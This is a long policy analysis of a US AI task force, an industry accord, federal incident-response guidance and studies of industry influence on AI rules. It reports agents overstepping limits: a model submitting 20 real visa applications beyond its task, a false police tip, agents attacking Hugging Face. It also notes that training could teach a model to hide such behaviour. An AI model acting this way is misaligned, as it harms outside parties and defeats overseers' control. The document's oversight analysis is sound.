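The accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks these promises. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government does not appoint the auditors or prescribe how they test, and that the companies will meet regularly to set standards themselves. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text, quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, leaves open the possibility of legal requirements: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

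If Congress turned the companies' standards into law, six of the richest companies in AI would have written the rules for all the others. Google can easily form an independent board committee because most of its directors are already outsiders. A startup with a board of two founders and an investor would have to recruit new directors first. Companies that write their own standards may also make them too easy to meet, and a law based on them would protect the public poorly.

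### The charter and who does what

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on his social network on October 4. It reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is the chairman. He ran the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, in Trump's first term. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members. The charter lists two outside participants, the venture capitalist David Sacks and former secretary of state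 Condoleezza Rice, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

Arab News notes that Clayton spent most of his career as a Wall Street lawyer and has no background in technology. He is therefore less beholden to AI companies than a former AI executive might be, but depends more on other people's technical judgment.

The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on October 15, and has 120 days from then, until around February 12, 2027, to give Trump a report. Hindustan Times lists the topics as AI's risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of excessive regulation. Under the charter, the task force must also consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around their safeguards.

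The public knows the charter mainly through the Wall Street Journal's report. Read literally, its warning against capture that would "stifle innovation and competition" covers only the kind that adds rules and shuts out rivals. Corrosive capture, which weakens rules, may not slow innovation at all. The topics for the final report likewise include excessive regulation but not companies' influence over officials. The task force could obey the charter's warnings against overregulation and capture by proposing no rules, but that would be harder to reconcile with its duty to plan for threats from AI.

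The table shows how the task force divided the work, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*.

| Work | Led by |
|---|---|
| Carrying out the White House Accord | Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director |
| Reports of incidents, and the government's response | Michael |
| Critical infrastructure | Kupor |
| Law enforcement and consumer protection | Ferguson |
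| Study of AI's risks | Sacks |

The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) probably does not apply to the task force. Under the appeals court's decision on Vice President Cheney's energy group, including Sacks and Rice would trigger the law only if they had a vote or a veto, and the charter reportedly treats them as participants rather than members. The task force can therefore meet companies in private.

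### Anthropic's visa applications and the demand for reports

The task force dealt with its first case before it had formally met. Anthropic had been testing whether a model could fill out a practice copy of a US government form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how the copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

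Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the State Department on October 8. The next day the task force's leaders said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. They called this "not optional" and said they would not tolerate delays. But they did not define an incident, give a deadline in hours or days, or name a penalty.

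The leaders probably could not have enforced this demand. They cited a memorandum of understanding with the leading AI companies, apparently the accord, but none of the accord's four layers requires a company to notify the government. The charter also treats a legal duty to report as something to study, which suggests that the task force did not think existing law was enough.

Some laws require reports. California's SB 53 covers critical safety incidents, but state officials said the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the threshold. OpenAI notified European authorities about the attack, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, which describes both gaps, concludes that current rules do not reliably ensure that companies report incidents, let outsiders investigate them or learn from them. The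 public heard about recent cases from the companies involved, their victims, independent researchers and government testers.

### The incident guidance of October 16

The day after the task force's first meeting, the federal standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents, which are AI models that can act on their own.

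NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits, stated or unstated. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but did not. If an attacker tricks an agent into doing something, the guidance counts the action as instructed, so a hijacked agent is mainly a conventional security problem.

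The visa applications show why a new category was useful. In a normal cybersecurity incident, the target is a computer system or its data. The State Department's systems were never compromised, but the model went beyond its task and dealt with an outside organization without permission. This seems to fit the new definition, although it is debatable whether 20 incomplete forms were "significant".

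One recommended precaution might have prevented the applications. Under it, companies would let agents reach only approved websites, where possible, and would send any necessary traffic through a monitored gateway. There was no reason to approve the State Department's site for a test that used a practice form.

The rest of the guidance covers what to do once something has gone wrong. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarizes the main steps. A company should:

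- shut down the agent and pause similar ones;
- keep the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), its logs and any actions that the controls had blocked, as far as investigators need them;
- have people verify the main facts, and check them again with models from a different family, which are less likely to share the same faults;
- replay the incident before restarting, to see whether the new controls would have caught it;
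- notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, and make any reports the law requires;
- voluntarily send further details to CAISSI, the government's AI testing center, and to the NSA.

The guidance also warns that, because a model learns from its training runs, a careless response to an incident could reinforce the behavior that caused it or teach the model to hide that behavior better. The company should design its recovery to avoid both.

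The practices carry little risk of overregulation because they are voluntary and mainly for organizations whose very capable agents work on long tasks with little supervision. Whether a company falls in that group depends on what its agents can do, which matches the danger better than its revenue would. However, National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably. A small company could then lose a lawsuit for skipping a step that no law required. A common scale for the severity of incidents would help courts avoid expecting the full procedure after a trivial mistake, but the agencies have left that scale to future work.

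Companies still decide how, when and what to report, as *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) noted at the end of November. This is a form of information capture, because officials learn about failures mainly from the people with the most reason to play them down. A legal duty to report serious incidents would address this problem. A company with no such incidents would have nothing to file, so the duty would cost careful small developers little beyond the monitoring they need anyway.

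Heavy fines could, however, give companies a reason not to look for incidents. US aviation has a partial solution. Since the 1970s, pilots who report their accidental violations to a confidential NASA program within ten days have usually escaped penalties. Congress could similarly punish AI companies much more severely for concealing an incident than for the incident itself. Michael's committee, which is supposed to design a way for companies to send the government early warnings, could recommend such a rule.

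### Deadlines for auditors and boards

The accord set no deadlines for the companies' promises. On December 3, task force officials met representatives of the six companies, with SpaceX in place of xAI, which it owns. The table shows the dates they agreed on, from a White House statement reported by Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
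|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

Dates make the promises easier to check, since by New Year's Day anyone can ask a company who its auditor is. But Stan notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The hiring deadline falls six weeks before the end of the task force's 120 days, so the task force's advice on standards for advanced models will probably reach Trump before most of the audits are complete.

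A larger weakness is that the companies choose and pay the auditors. US accounting had a similar problem before 2002. Arthur Andersen approved the misleading accounts of the energy company Enron while earning slightly more from other work for Enron than from the audit. After Enron collapsed, Congress gave the choice of auditor to independent directors, banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and created a board to inspect auditing firms.

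The White House Accord borrows this system's independent board committee, which receives the auditor's reports, but it does not provide for anyone to inspect the auditors. It also sets no common method of testing. One company's auditor could check only whether written procedures exist, while another's spends months trying to make a model misbehave, and both companies could say they had passed an audit. The task force could expose the difference by asking each company to publish its auditor's name, fee and methods.

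### What Clayton and Kupor expect from finance

El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that Clayton pointed to finance as an example to follow, because the SEC and the Federal Reserve had developed risk models with the industry. Cooperation makes sense because bankers know their own positions best, just as AI developers know their own models best.

Finance also offers a warning about voluntary regulation. In 2004 the SEC let the five largest independent investment banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed to cover possible losses, and in return the banks voluntarily accepted closer supervision. Economists still disagree about how much this contributed to the financial crisis, but by September 2008 Lehman Brothers had gone bankrupt and Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch had sold themselves to avoid collapse. The SEC's chairman, Christopher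 Cox, closed the program that month and said voluntary regulation did not work. Clayton knows this period well because he represented Barclays when it bought some of Lehman's assets.

The Federal Reserve's later stress tests are a better precedent. The Fed sets out a hypothetical severe recession, collects detailed data from the banks and estimates their losses with its own models, so the banks cannot choose or grade their own test. For AI, CAISSI could design a set of tests that every company's auditor has to run. Companies can train their models to pass a test they know in advance, so CAISSI would have to keep writing new ones, which would require more money and staff than it has had.

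Kupor expects the missing penalties to come from another part of finance, securities law. According to Curi, Kupor and other officials think that outside audits and direct reports to boards have consequences under that law that rival those of government oversight. For example, an auditor might tell the board that a model's safeguards don't work, while the company tells investors that they do. If the share price falls when the truth comes out, investors can sue the company and the SEC can fine it. Directors who ignored the auditor's warnings may also face claims from shareholders.

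This threat is real for Google, Meta and Nvidia, which are publicly traded, and Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October. But securities law protects investors from being misled and does not protect everyone else from a dangerous product. A company that admits in its filings that its agents might attack other companies' computers has been honest with investors and can keep running them. Lawyers may even advise a company to ask its auditor narrower questions, so the board receives fewer written warnings that someone could later use in court.

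### Kupor's background and his case against fixed rules

Kupor was the first employee of Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that campaigned against California's SB 1047, and was a managing partner there until he joined the government in 2025. The firm's founders also helped fund the Leading the Future network. Like all officials who need Senate confirmation, Kupor had to file a public financial disclosure and agree on how to handle conflicts of interest before taking office. These rules cover an official's financial interests but don't address any outlook he acquired over 16 years in venture capital.

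A venture capital firm makes money when some of its many startups grow quickly, so it usually dislikes rules that slow them down. If Kupor has kept his old firm's outlook, he would be suspicious of a licensing agency that might protect OpenAI and Google, which might help him guard against the capture his charter describes. But he could also be too willing to forgo safeguards that burden startups, which might make him a poor guard against corrosive capture.

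His argument that fixed rules would soon go out of date is strong against detailed technical requirements. A law written in early 2026 might have listed tests that the best models could pass by autumn. The three agencies also expect new technical solutions to change how companies apply the October guidance, which they labeled version 1.0.

The argument is much weaker against fixed procedures, such as a duty to report an incident within three days. The accord relies on four such procedures, and Kupor evidently does not consider that a mistake, so his objection is not a reason to keep them voluntary. He does not seem to rule out binding rules, since he has suggested that federal agencies may end up regulating AI in their own fields, as the 2024 House task force recommended.

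### The science council's risk report

At its first meeting, the task force asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on AI's risks. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, lists three areas for the council to evaluate:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure;
- biosecurity and technology that has both peaceful and military uses;
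- "model control and accountability".

Sacks co-chairs the council with Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Clayton said that Sacks would lead the risk study. The members Trump appointed in March 2026 included Zuckerberg and Huang, who signed the accord six months later, and Marc Andreessen, a founder of Kupor's old firm. Council members who run or invest in AI companies would therefore help judge whether those companies have their models under control.

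The council needs people who understand the technology, but it could have heard from Zuckerberg and Huang as witnesses without giving them a say in the conclusions. President Johnson's communications task force did something like this in 1968, when it consulted telephone companies early and then kept them away from the final text.

Sacks has accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win regulation, and he was wary of the voluntary model reviews that the White House planned in spring 2026. Officials rewrote the draft order to forbid mandatory licensing, but Sacks still worried that the reviews might become compulsory, according to Tech Policy Press. Curi groups Michael with Sacks, while Bessent and Wiles have worked behind the scenes for some oversight.

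These divisions make it less likely that the industry controls the whole task force. Sacks also opposed AI regulation long before he received this assignment, which complicates any charge that he was captured. If his report plays down the risks, the reason may be conviction rather than pressure from companies. Carpenter and Moss's standard requires evidence that the industry's own actions shifted the policy, which nobody could have shown in early December, when the council had not yet published its findings.

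Conflict-of-interest law gives limited protection. It generally bars federal officials, including temporary ones, from working on particular matters in which they have a financial interest, but officials can get waivers. In 2025 the White House gave waivers to Sacks, who was AI adviser until his time as a temporary government employee ran out, so that he could work on AI and cryptocurrency while keeping some investments. The ban also does not cover very broad policy questions that affect many different groups. A general report on AI risk could count as one, so members might be able to work on it legally even if its advice affected their finances.

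The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) may help more. It applies to the council because the council has outside members, so the council normally has to deliberate in public before it adopts a report. But federal rules let a smaller group draft the report in private if that group reports to the full council rather than directly to the government. Outsiders may see the finished text and the final discussion, but not who proposed deleting a risk from an early draft. The council could address this by publishing the drafts and letting dissenting members add their own statements.

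### Enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission

In October Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing by AI companies. This makes the accord slightly more enforceable than it looks. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and has done so for years with websites that broke their own privacy promises. If an AI company advertised its models as independently audited but had no auditor, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive. It could do much less about a weak audit, because the accord does not promise a strong one. Too many deception cases might also lead companies to promise less.

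The FTC has already looked into some of the companies that signed. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Google's parent company, to explain how they test and limit the harm that companion chatbots can do to children. The orders were legally binding, but the FTC did not accuse the companies of breaking the law. Companies that had captured the agency would not have wanted such an inquiry. In September 2026, three weeks before Trump named him a vice chair, Ferguson also publicly attacked the request for an antitrust waiver.

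Ferguson's record is mainly evidence against capture by incumbents who want protection from rivals. It is weaker evidence of whether he would support new safety rules. His agency can also act only within its existing powers, and policing misleading advertisements would not address the main danger from an AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computers.

Democrats in Congress have focused on this lack of authority. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia welcomed Clayton's appointment but said the administration had "resisted meaningful safeguards without offering a serious alternative". He also complained that nobody knew whether Clayton could set safety standards or review models. Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that the task force had no durable strategy backed by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer wondered whether it would be more than a public relations exercise.

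Their criticism was somewhat stronger in October than it is now. When Trump announced the task force, nothing he had released gave it a role in enforcing the accord. The task force has since taken charge of carrying out the accord and obtained dates from all six companies. Trahan's point still holds, because Trump or a future president could dissolve the group and drop the deadlines without asking Congress.

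### Meeting the charter's aims together

By early December the task force had done almost nothing that could count as overregulation. Auditors, a safety team and a few board meetings are minor expenses for the six companies that agreed to them. Smaller developers have no new legal duties, so the steps have not created a formal barrier to entry. Customers could create an informal barrier if they started insisting on audited models, as large companies often do with other software.

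These aims are harder to reconcile with protection against serious threats. The lightest way to avoid overregulation is to let companies set the standards, choose the auditors and decide which incidents to report, but each of these powers makes corrosive capture easier. Stricter rules would not necessarily harm competition. Public standards meetings, inspections of the auditors and a duty to report serious incidents would all make capture harder, and they would cost most startups nothing if they applied only to developers of very capable models.

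The task force could immediately reduce the risk of capture by listening to people outside the AI industry. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, the White House said it would consult consumer protection groups and civil liberties advocates as well as AI companies. Kupor told Curi that his first priority would be to hear from the energy, manufacturing, security and finance industries. These industries have some reason to resist AI developers because they use AI and could suffer from its failures, but they also want cheap and powerful models.

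Consultation works better when outsiders can see its effects. The Clinton administration put a draft of its 1997 internet framework online for comment seven months before the final version, and the California working group published a draft in 2025 before it finished. Clayton's group has less time, but it could still release a draft in January with a list of the companies and organizations it has met. Readers could then check whether a proposal such as mandatory incident reporting was dropped from the final version, and who had argued against it.

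## What studies of industry influence on AI policy have measured

Since 2024, researchers have studied how companies influence AI policy by interviewing experts, coding news articles and analyzing public comments. They have found many attempts at influence but much less evidence that these attempts changed a rule. Estimates of what AI rules cost rest on even weaker evidence.

### What experts said in early 2024

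Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, held 17 interviews with AI policy specialists in January and February 2024. The specialists were mostly Americans from universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, along with one current and one former congressional staffer. The researchers did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They asked what companies wanted from policy, then showed the interviewees a list of ways to influence it and asked which mattered most. The most common answers were:

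- agenda-setting, or steering officials towards some problems and solutions and away from others (15 of 17 interviews);
- advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners (13);
- influence over academics through funding and access to computing power (10);
- information management, or choosing what to disclose about a model (9);
- the status of executives and engineers (7);
- influence over the media (7).

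Most interviewees did not think companies had captured US AI policy. They worried mainly that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules to hold back competitors, which David Sacks later accused Anthropic of doing. One said AI companies weren't seeking such protection yet because their products were not commercially successful. That reason is out of date, since Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026. Another thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

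The counts reflect what people outside the companies noticed, and the list may have prompted some answers. The counts don't show how often a tactic worked. The interviewees also disagreed about what AI regulation should achieve. They named 14 goals, and only preventing harm came up in more than seven interviews. This disagreement makes it harder to apply Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof for capture to AI, because that standard starts with a statement of the public interest.

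Wei and colleagues recommended more technical expertise in government and civil society, research funding from outside industry, stricter disclosure and ethics rules, better access for civil society, and procedural safeguards. The first recommendation has since gained some support from the work of the UK's AI Security Institute, whose testers found vulnerabilities in models that the developers had already tested. Later researchers have tried to use data instead of experts' impressions.

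### Counting influence in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, looked for signs of capture in news reports. They drew up a list of 27 mechanisms in five categories:

- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and political donations;
- conflicts of interest, such as the revolving door;
- market influence, such as setting standards through an industry group;
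- evasion of the law, which includes ignoring existing rules and retaliating against whistleblowers;
- influence over knowledge and public debate, such as paying for research or playing down risks.

They applied this list to 100 articles. They drew 25 at random from a pool that the team's experts had collected. The other 75 were Reuters reports, found by searching for AI policy news about the US, the EU and the UK in three periods. The first ran from October 2023 to February 2024 and covered Britain's AI summit and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. The others covered the months around the 2024 summit in South Korea and the 2025 summit in Paris. Two researchers separately marked the mechanisms they saw in each article, then discussed their differences until they agreed.

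The researchers found 249 instances. Influence over knowledge and debate was the most common category, followed by evasion of the law, mostly by companies disregarding or stretching antitrust, privacy, copyright and labor laws. The argument that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16% of the articles, and complaints about red tape in 15%. Of the ten revolving-door cases, six were in the US, three in the UK and one in France.

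These numbers depend heavily on the researchers' choices. Before discussing the articles, the two readers had marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100, and had marked no mechanism in common in 35. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the team's own pool but only 3% of the Reuters reports. Because this share varies so much with the choice of articles, it is a poor measure of how much AI companies lobby.

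The definitions are also too broad. One mechanism, "playing victim", covers public complaints about unfair rules, and the researchers treat the claim that regulation stifles innovation as a way to rationalize capture. But sometimes regulation does stifle innovation, as when the FCC delayed voice mail. If AT&T had complained publicly about the delay, this method could have counted the complaint as a sign of capture.

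Even if news reports of industry influence were coded perfectly, they would not show that policy changed. Sam Altman's 2023 proposal for a licensing agency was widely covered, but Congress never created the agency. A company that quietly persuades an official to narrow one definition can get what it wanted without ever appearing in the news. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs or what effects these mechanisms have. Their count of news reports therefore can't justify their call for policymakers to treat capture as an emergency.

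### The evidence in public comments

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined comments that different groups submitted to ten US federal agencies on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. They removed duplicates, mass campaigns and comments shorter than two pages, then used an AI model to extract the sources cited in each of the remaining 2,664 comments.

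Businesses wrote 709 of these comments, or 27%, more than any other group. Industry's full share was larger, because the researchers counted trade associations in a separate category with other coalitions. The researchers had also removed more than 8,000 short comments from individuals, so businesses wrote a smaller share of all the comments the agencies received.

The table shows the study's estimates for a comment of typical length.

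| Who commented | Sources cited | Research articles cited, compared with businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 2.5 | 0.6 times as many |
| Businesses | 4.0 | – |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 | No clear difference |
| Government bodies | 8.6 | 5.6 times as many |
| Civil society groups | 9.3 | 3.4 times as many |
| Universities | 9.6 | About 8 times as many |

On this measure, businesses do not overwhelm agencies with technical evidence, contrary to what Wagner's theory of information capture might suggest. Similarly, only one of the 2024 interviews mentioned that tactic. But Wagner was concerned with the total volume of material, whereas the table compares comments of equal length, and the researchers left out reports attached as supplements. Counting citations also misses the most important kind of information capture. A developer that describes how its own unreleased model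 behaves may have nothing to cite, and officials may have no way to check the description.

The researchers also looked at how often commenters cited their own organization's work. Of the commenters in this part of the study, 38 (5%) made 55% of these citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups and ten were businesses, so industry is not alone in narrowing the evidence this way. However, 64% of businesses' citations of their own research were to papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39% for universities.

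The title comes from the political scientist Roger Pielke, who uses "honest broker" to mean an expert who widens a decision-maker's range of options. Tran and colleagues put civil society groups in this role because the groups cite many kinds of sources. This is a generous reading, since a comment can cite a court ruling, a news story and ten papers that all support the same policy. The researchers did not record which policies the comments favored.

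They also could not test whether comments changed any rules, partly because many of the requests have not led to a rule. Research on other subjects is mixed. Some studies they review found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. But Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love thinks agencies often discuss comments to protect a rule in court. An agency that responds to a company's comment at length may therefore have rejected the change the company wanted.

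### Safety methods as an argument against oversight

Citation counts don't show how companies use technical claims. Yew and Judge describe how a company can use a protective technology either to avoid an existing rule or to persuade lawmakers to write a different one. They borrow this distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who drew it in 2003.

Federated learning trains a model on users' own devices, so their raw data never reaches the company. In 2021 Google told the EU that such techniques would make it difficult to comply with parts of the draft AI Act that required companies to document their datasets and let authorities inspect them. Federated learning can protect users' privacy, but accepting Google's argument would also have kept the data away from regulators. The final law contains no explicit exemption for these techniques.

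Safety tests can serve the second purpose. During the debate over California's SB 1047, Dario Amodei wrote that the immaturity of AI testing was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Anthropic's safety policy relies on such tests and says they can provide "strong evidence" of a model's abilities. Both statements can be true because a company can revise its policy much faster than a legislature can amend a law. But together they support letting the company regulate itself until the science matures, and nobody has defined when that will be. Lawmakers could ask a company that makes this argument which test results would change its position.

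Yew and Judge make no measurements, and they accept that these methods may protect people as promised. They also note that Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, which the final law largely did. But researchers and small developers wanted this too, so Google's request may have made no difference. Finding out whether it did would require following the rule from draft to draft.

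### A California bill and its amendments

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) traces changes to AB 2013, a 2024 California law that requires AI developers to disclose information about their training data. After opponents objected to early versions, lawmakers narrowed the definition of AI and replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary". Later they allowed developers to give general ranges instead of exact amounts of data, and limited the bill to generative AI, which produces content such as text or images. The final law had no enforcement provisions of its own.

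This is better evidence of influence than a count of meetings, because the amendments came after the objections and addressed them. It does not prove capture, since a very broad definition of AI might have covered ordinary software that posed little risk, and narrowing it could have been good drafting. The weaker disclosure duty is harder to defend, because an artist may not be able to tell from a vague summary whether a company used their work.

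### The EU's code of practice

The best-documented case outside the United States is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that lawmakers added rules for these models to the AI Act late in the process and left them vague, so they called for a code to fill in the details. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognized way to show that they comply with the law. The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts to write the code, and they began in September 2024.

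About 1,000 participants could comment on the drafts, but they did not all have the same access. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and another group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that developers of large models attended separate workshops with the experts who led the drafting. Nearly half of the organizations reportedly invited were US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Other participants attended crowded online meetings, where they had to submit questions in advance and could not unmute themselves. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. One participant said the organizers told them at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

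The European Commission describes the process as inclusive and transparent. It says it invited developers to separate workshops because they are the main companies the code addresses. That is a reasonable ground for consulting them, since they know which tests are feasible, but it does not explain why, according to participants, the organizers failed to circulate the workshop minutes as promised. Google, however, complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered developers.

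The third draft, published in March 2025, was weaker than the second in several places, as Corporate Europe Observatory reports.

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A risk that developers had to assess | A risk "for potential consideration" |
| Datasets from other companies | Check that they respect copyright | Make "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" |
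| Copyright infringement | A ban on infringing uses of the model | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output |

Google and Microsoft had both asked for the change on discrimination, using identical words in confidential papers sent to EU governments. The campaigners' account of copyright is somewhat one-sided. The law firm Slaughter and May notes in *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* that the third draft kept most of the core commitments. Companies still had to forbid infringing uses in their terms of service, except for open-source models.

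The experts gave their own reason for the change on discrimination. They argued that the developer of a general-purpose model often can't know how other companies will use it, so a company that builds a hiring tool, for example, should be responsible for discrimination. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the final code, published in July 2025, still left fundamental rights off the list of risks that every developer must assess, but it required developers to look for other serious risks that their models might pose. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the AI Act, said in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* that lawmakers had secured important protections and that developers had "obtained important concessions". Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, but Meta refused.

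This case comes closer to Carpenter and Moss's standard than the others. The AI Act provides a benchmark for the public interest, and CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that the Act names harmful bias and discrimination among the risks of these models. The third draft moved away from that benchmark, and the lobbying papers show that two companies wanted this. A technology trade association used the same benchmark to reach the opposite conclusion, arguing on its website, Project DISCO, that the third draft still required more than the Act does.

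Causation is harder to establish. Companies had unusual leverage because the code would have been nearly useless if none of them signed it, and one civil society participant thought the drafters were conceding just enough to get signatures. But the US government was also pressing the Commission to weaken the code (Euronews, 2025), and the Commission had begun to emphasize competitiveness more. The experts may also have believed their own argument about hiring tools. The missing minutes could help show which of these mattered most. If this was capture, it was probably weak, since the public still has more protection with the code than without it.

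Two complaints about the code went to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. In the first, in June 2025, the campaigners objected that consultants who helped organize the drafting had ties to Microsoft, Google and other developers, according to Euronews. A professor of public management said such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest. The second complaint led to an inquiry in February 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act* describes the claim that the code excuses some developers from recording energy use, which the Act requires. This could be a clearer departure from the law than the change on discrimination, because it involves a specific duty.

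### What AI rules cost

No study of AI rules measures overregulation as carefully as the best research on the GDPR. The most widely quoted figures are forecasts for the AI Act's "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 and raise development costs by up to 17%.

The paper presents the 17% and the €400,000 as two ways of stating the same cost, but they match only for a project that costs about €2.4 million to develop. Both are upper limits. The 17% comes from a 2021 study for the European Commission, and the study's researchers later explained that it applied to companies with none of the required measures in place. A company that already tests its software and keeps records would pay less. Still, €400,000 would be a heavy burden for a company with €10 million in yearly revenue,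 since it amounts to 4% of that revenue.

Hub France IA's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022) asked European startups and venture capital firms how they expected the EU's AI Act to affect them. They answered a year before the EU settled the law's main terms, and they had an interest in lighter rules. Their answers can show which requirements worry small companies, but not how much compliance will cost.

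Tomić and Dragičević, in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, look for effects on innovation directly, using data on 4.7 million patent applications to compare the years before and after three sets of EU rules, including the AI Act. This method works less well for the AI Act than for older laws, because the Act took effect in stages from August 2024 and patent offices usually publish applications only after 18 months. A simple before-and-after comparison also can't separate the law's effect from the worldwide boom in AI that began at about the same time. Researchers studying the GDPR had more data. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), for example, tracks American and European investors separately from 2014 to 2020.

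Researchers will soon be able to replace some of these forecasts with records of actual costs, although costs alone can't show overregulation. Companies have not yet had to comply with the EU's high-risk duties or Colorado's 2024 law. The EU postponed its duties in 2026, largely because the technical standards were late, and Colorado replaced its law before it took effect. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, but it covers too few developers for a statistical comparison. The state could still ask each developer how much it spent on safety frameworks and incident reports, and how much of that work it was doing before the law applied.
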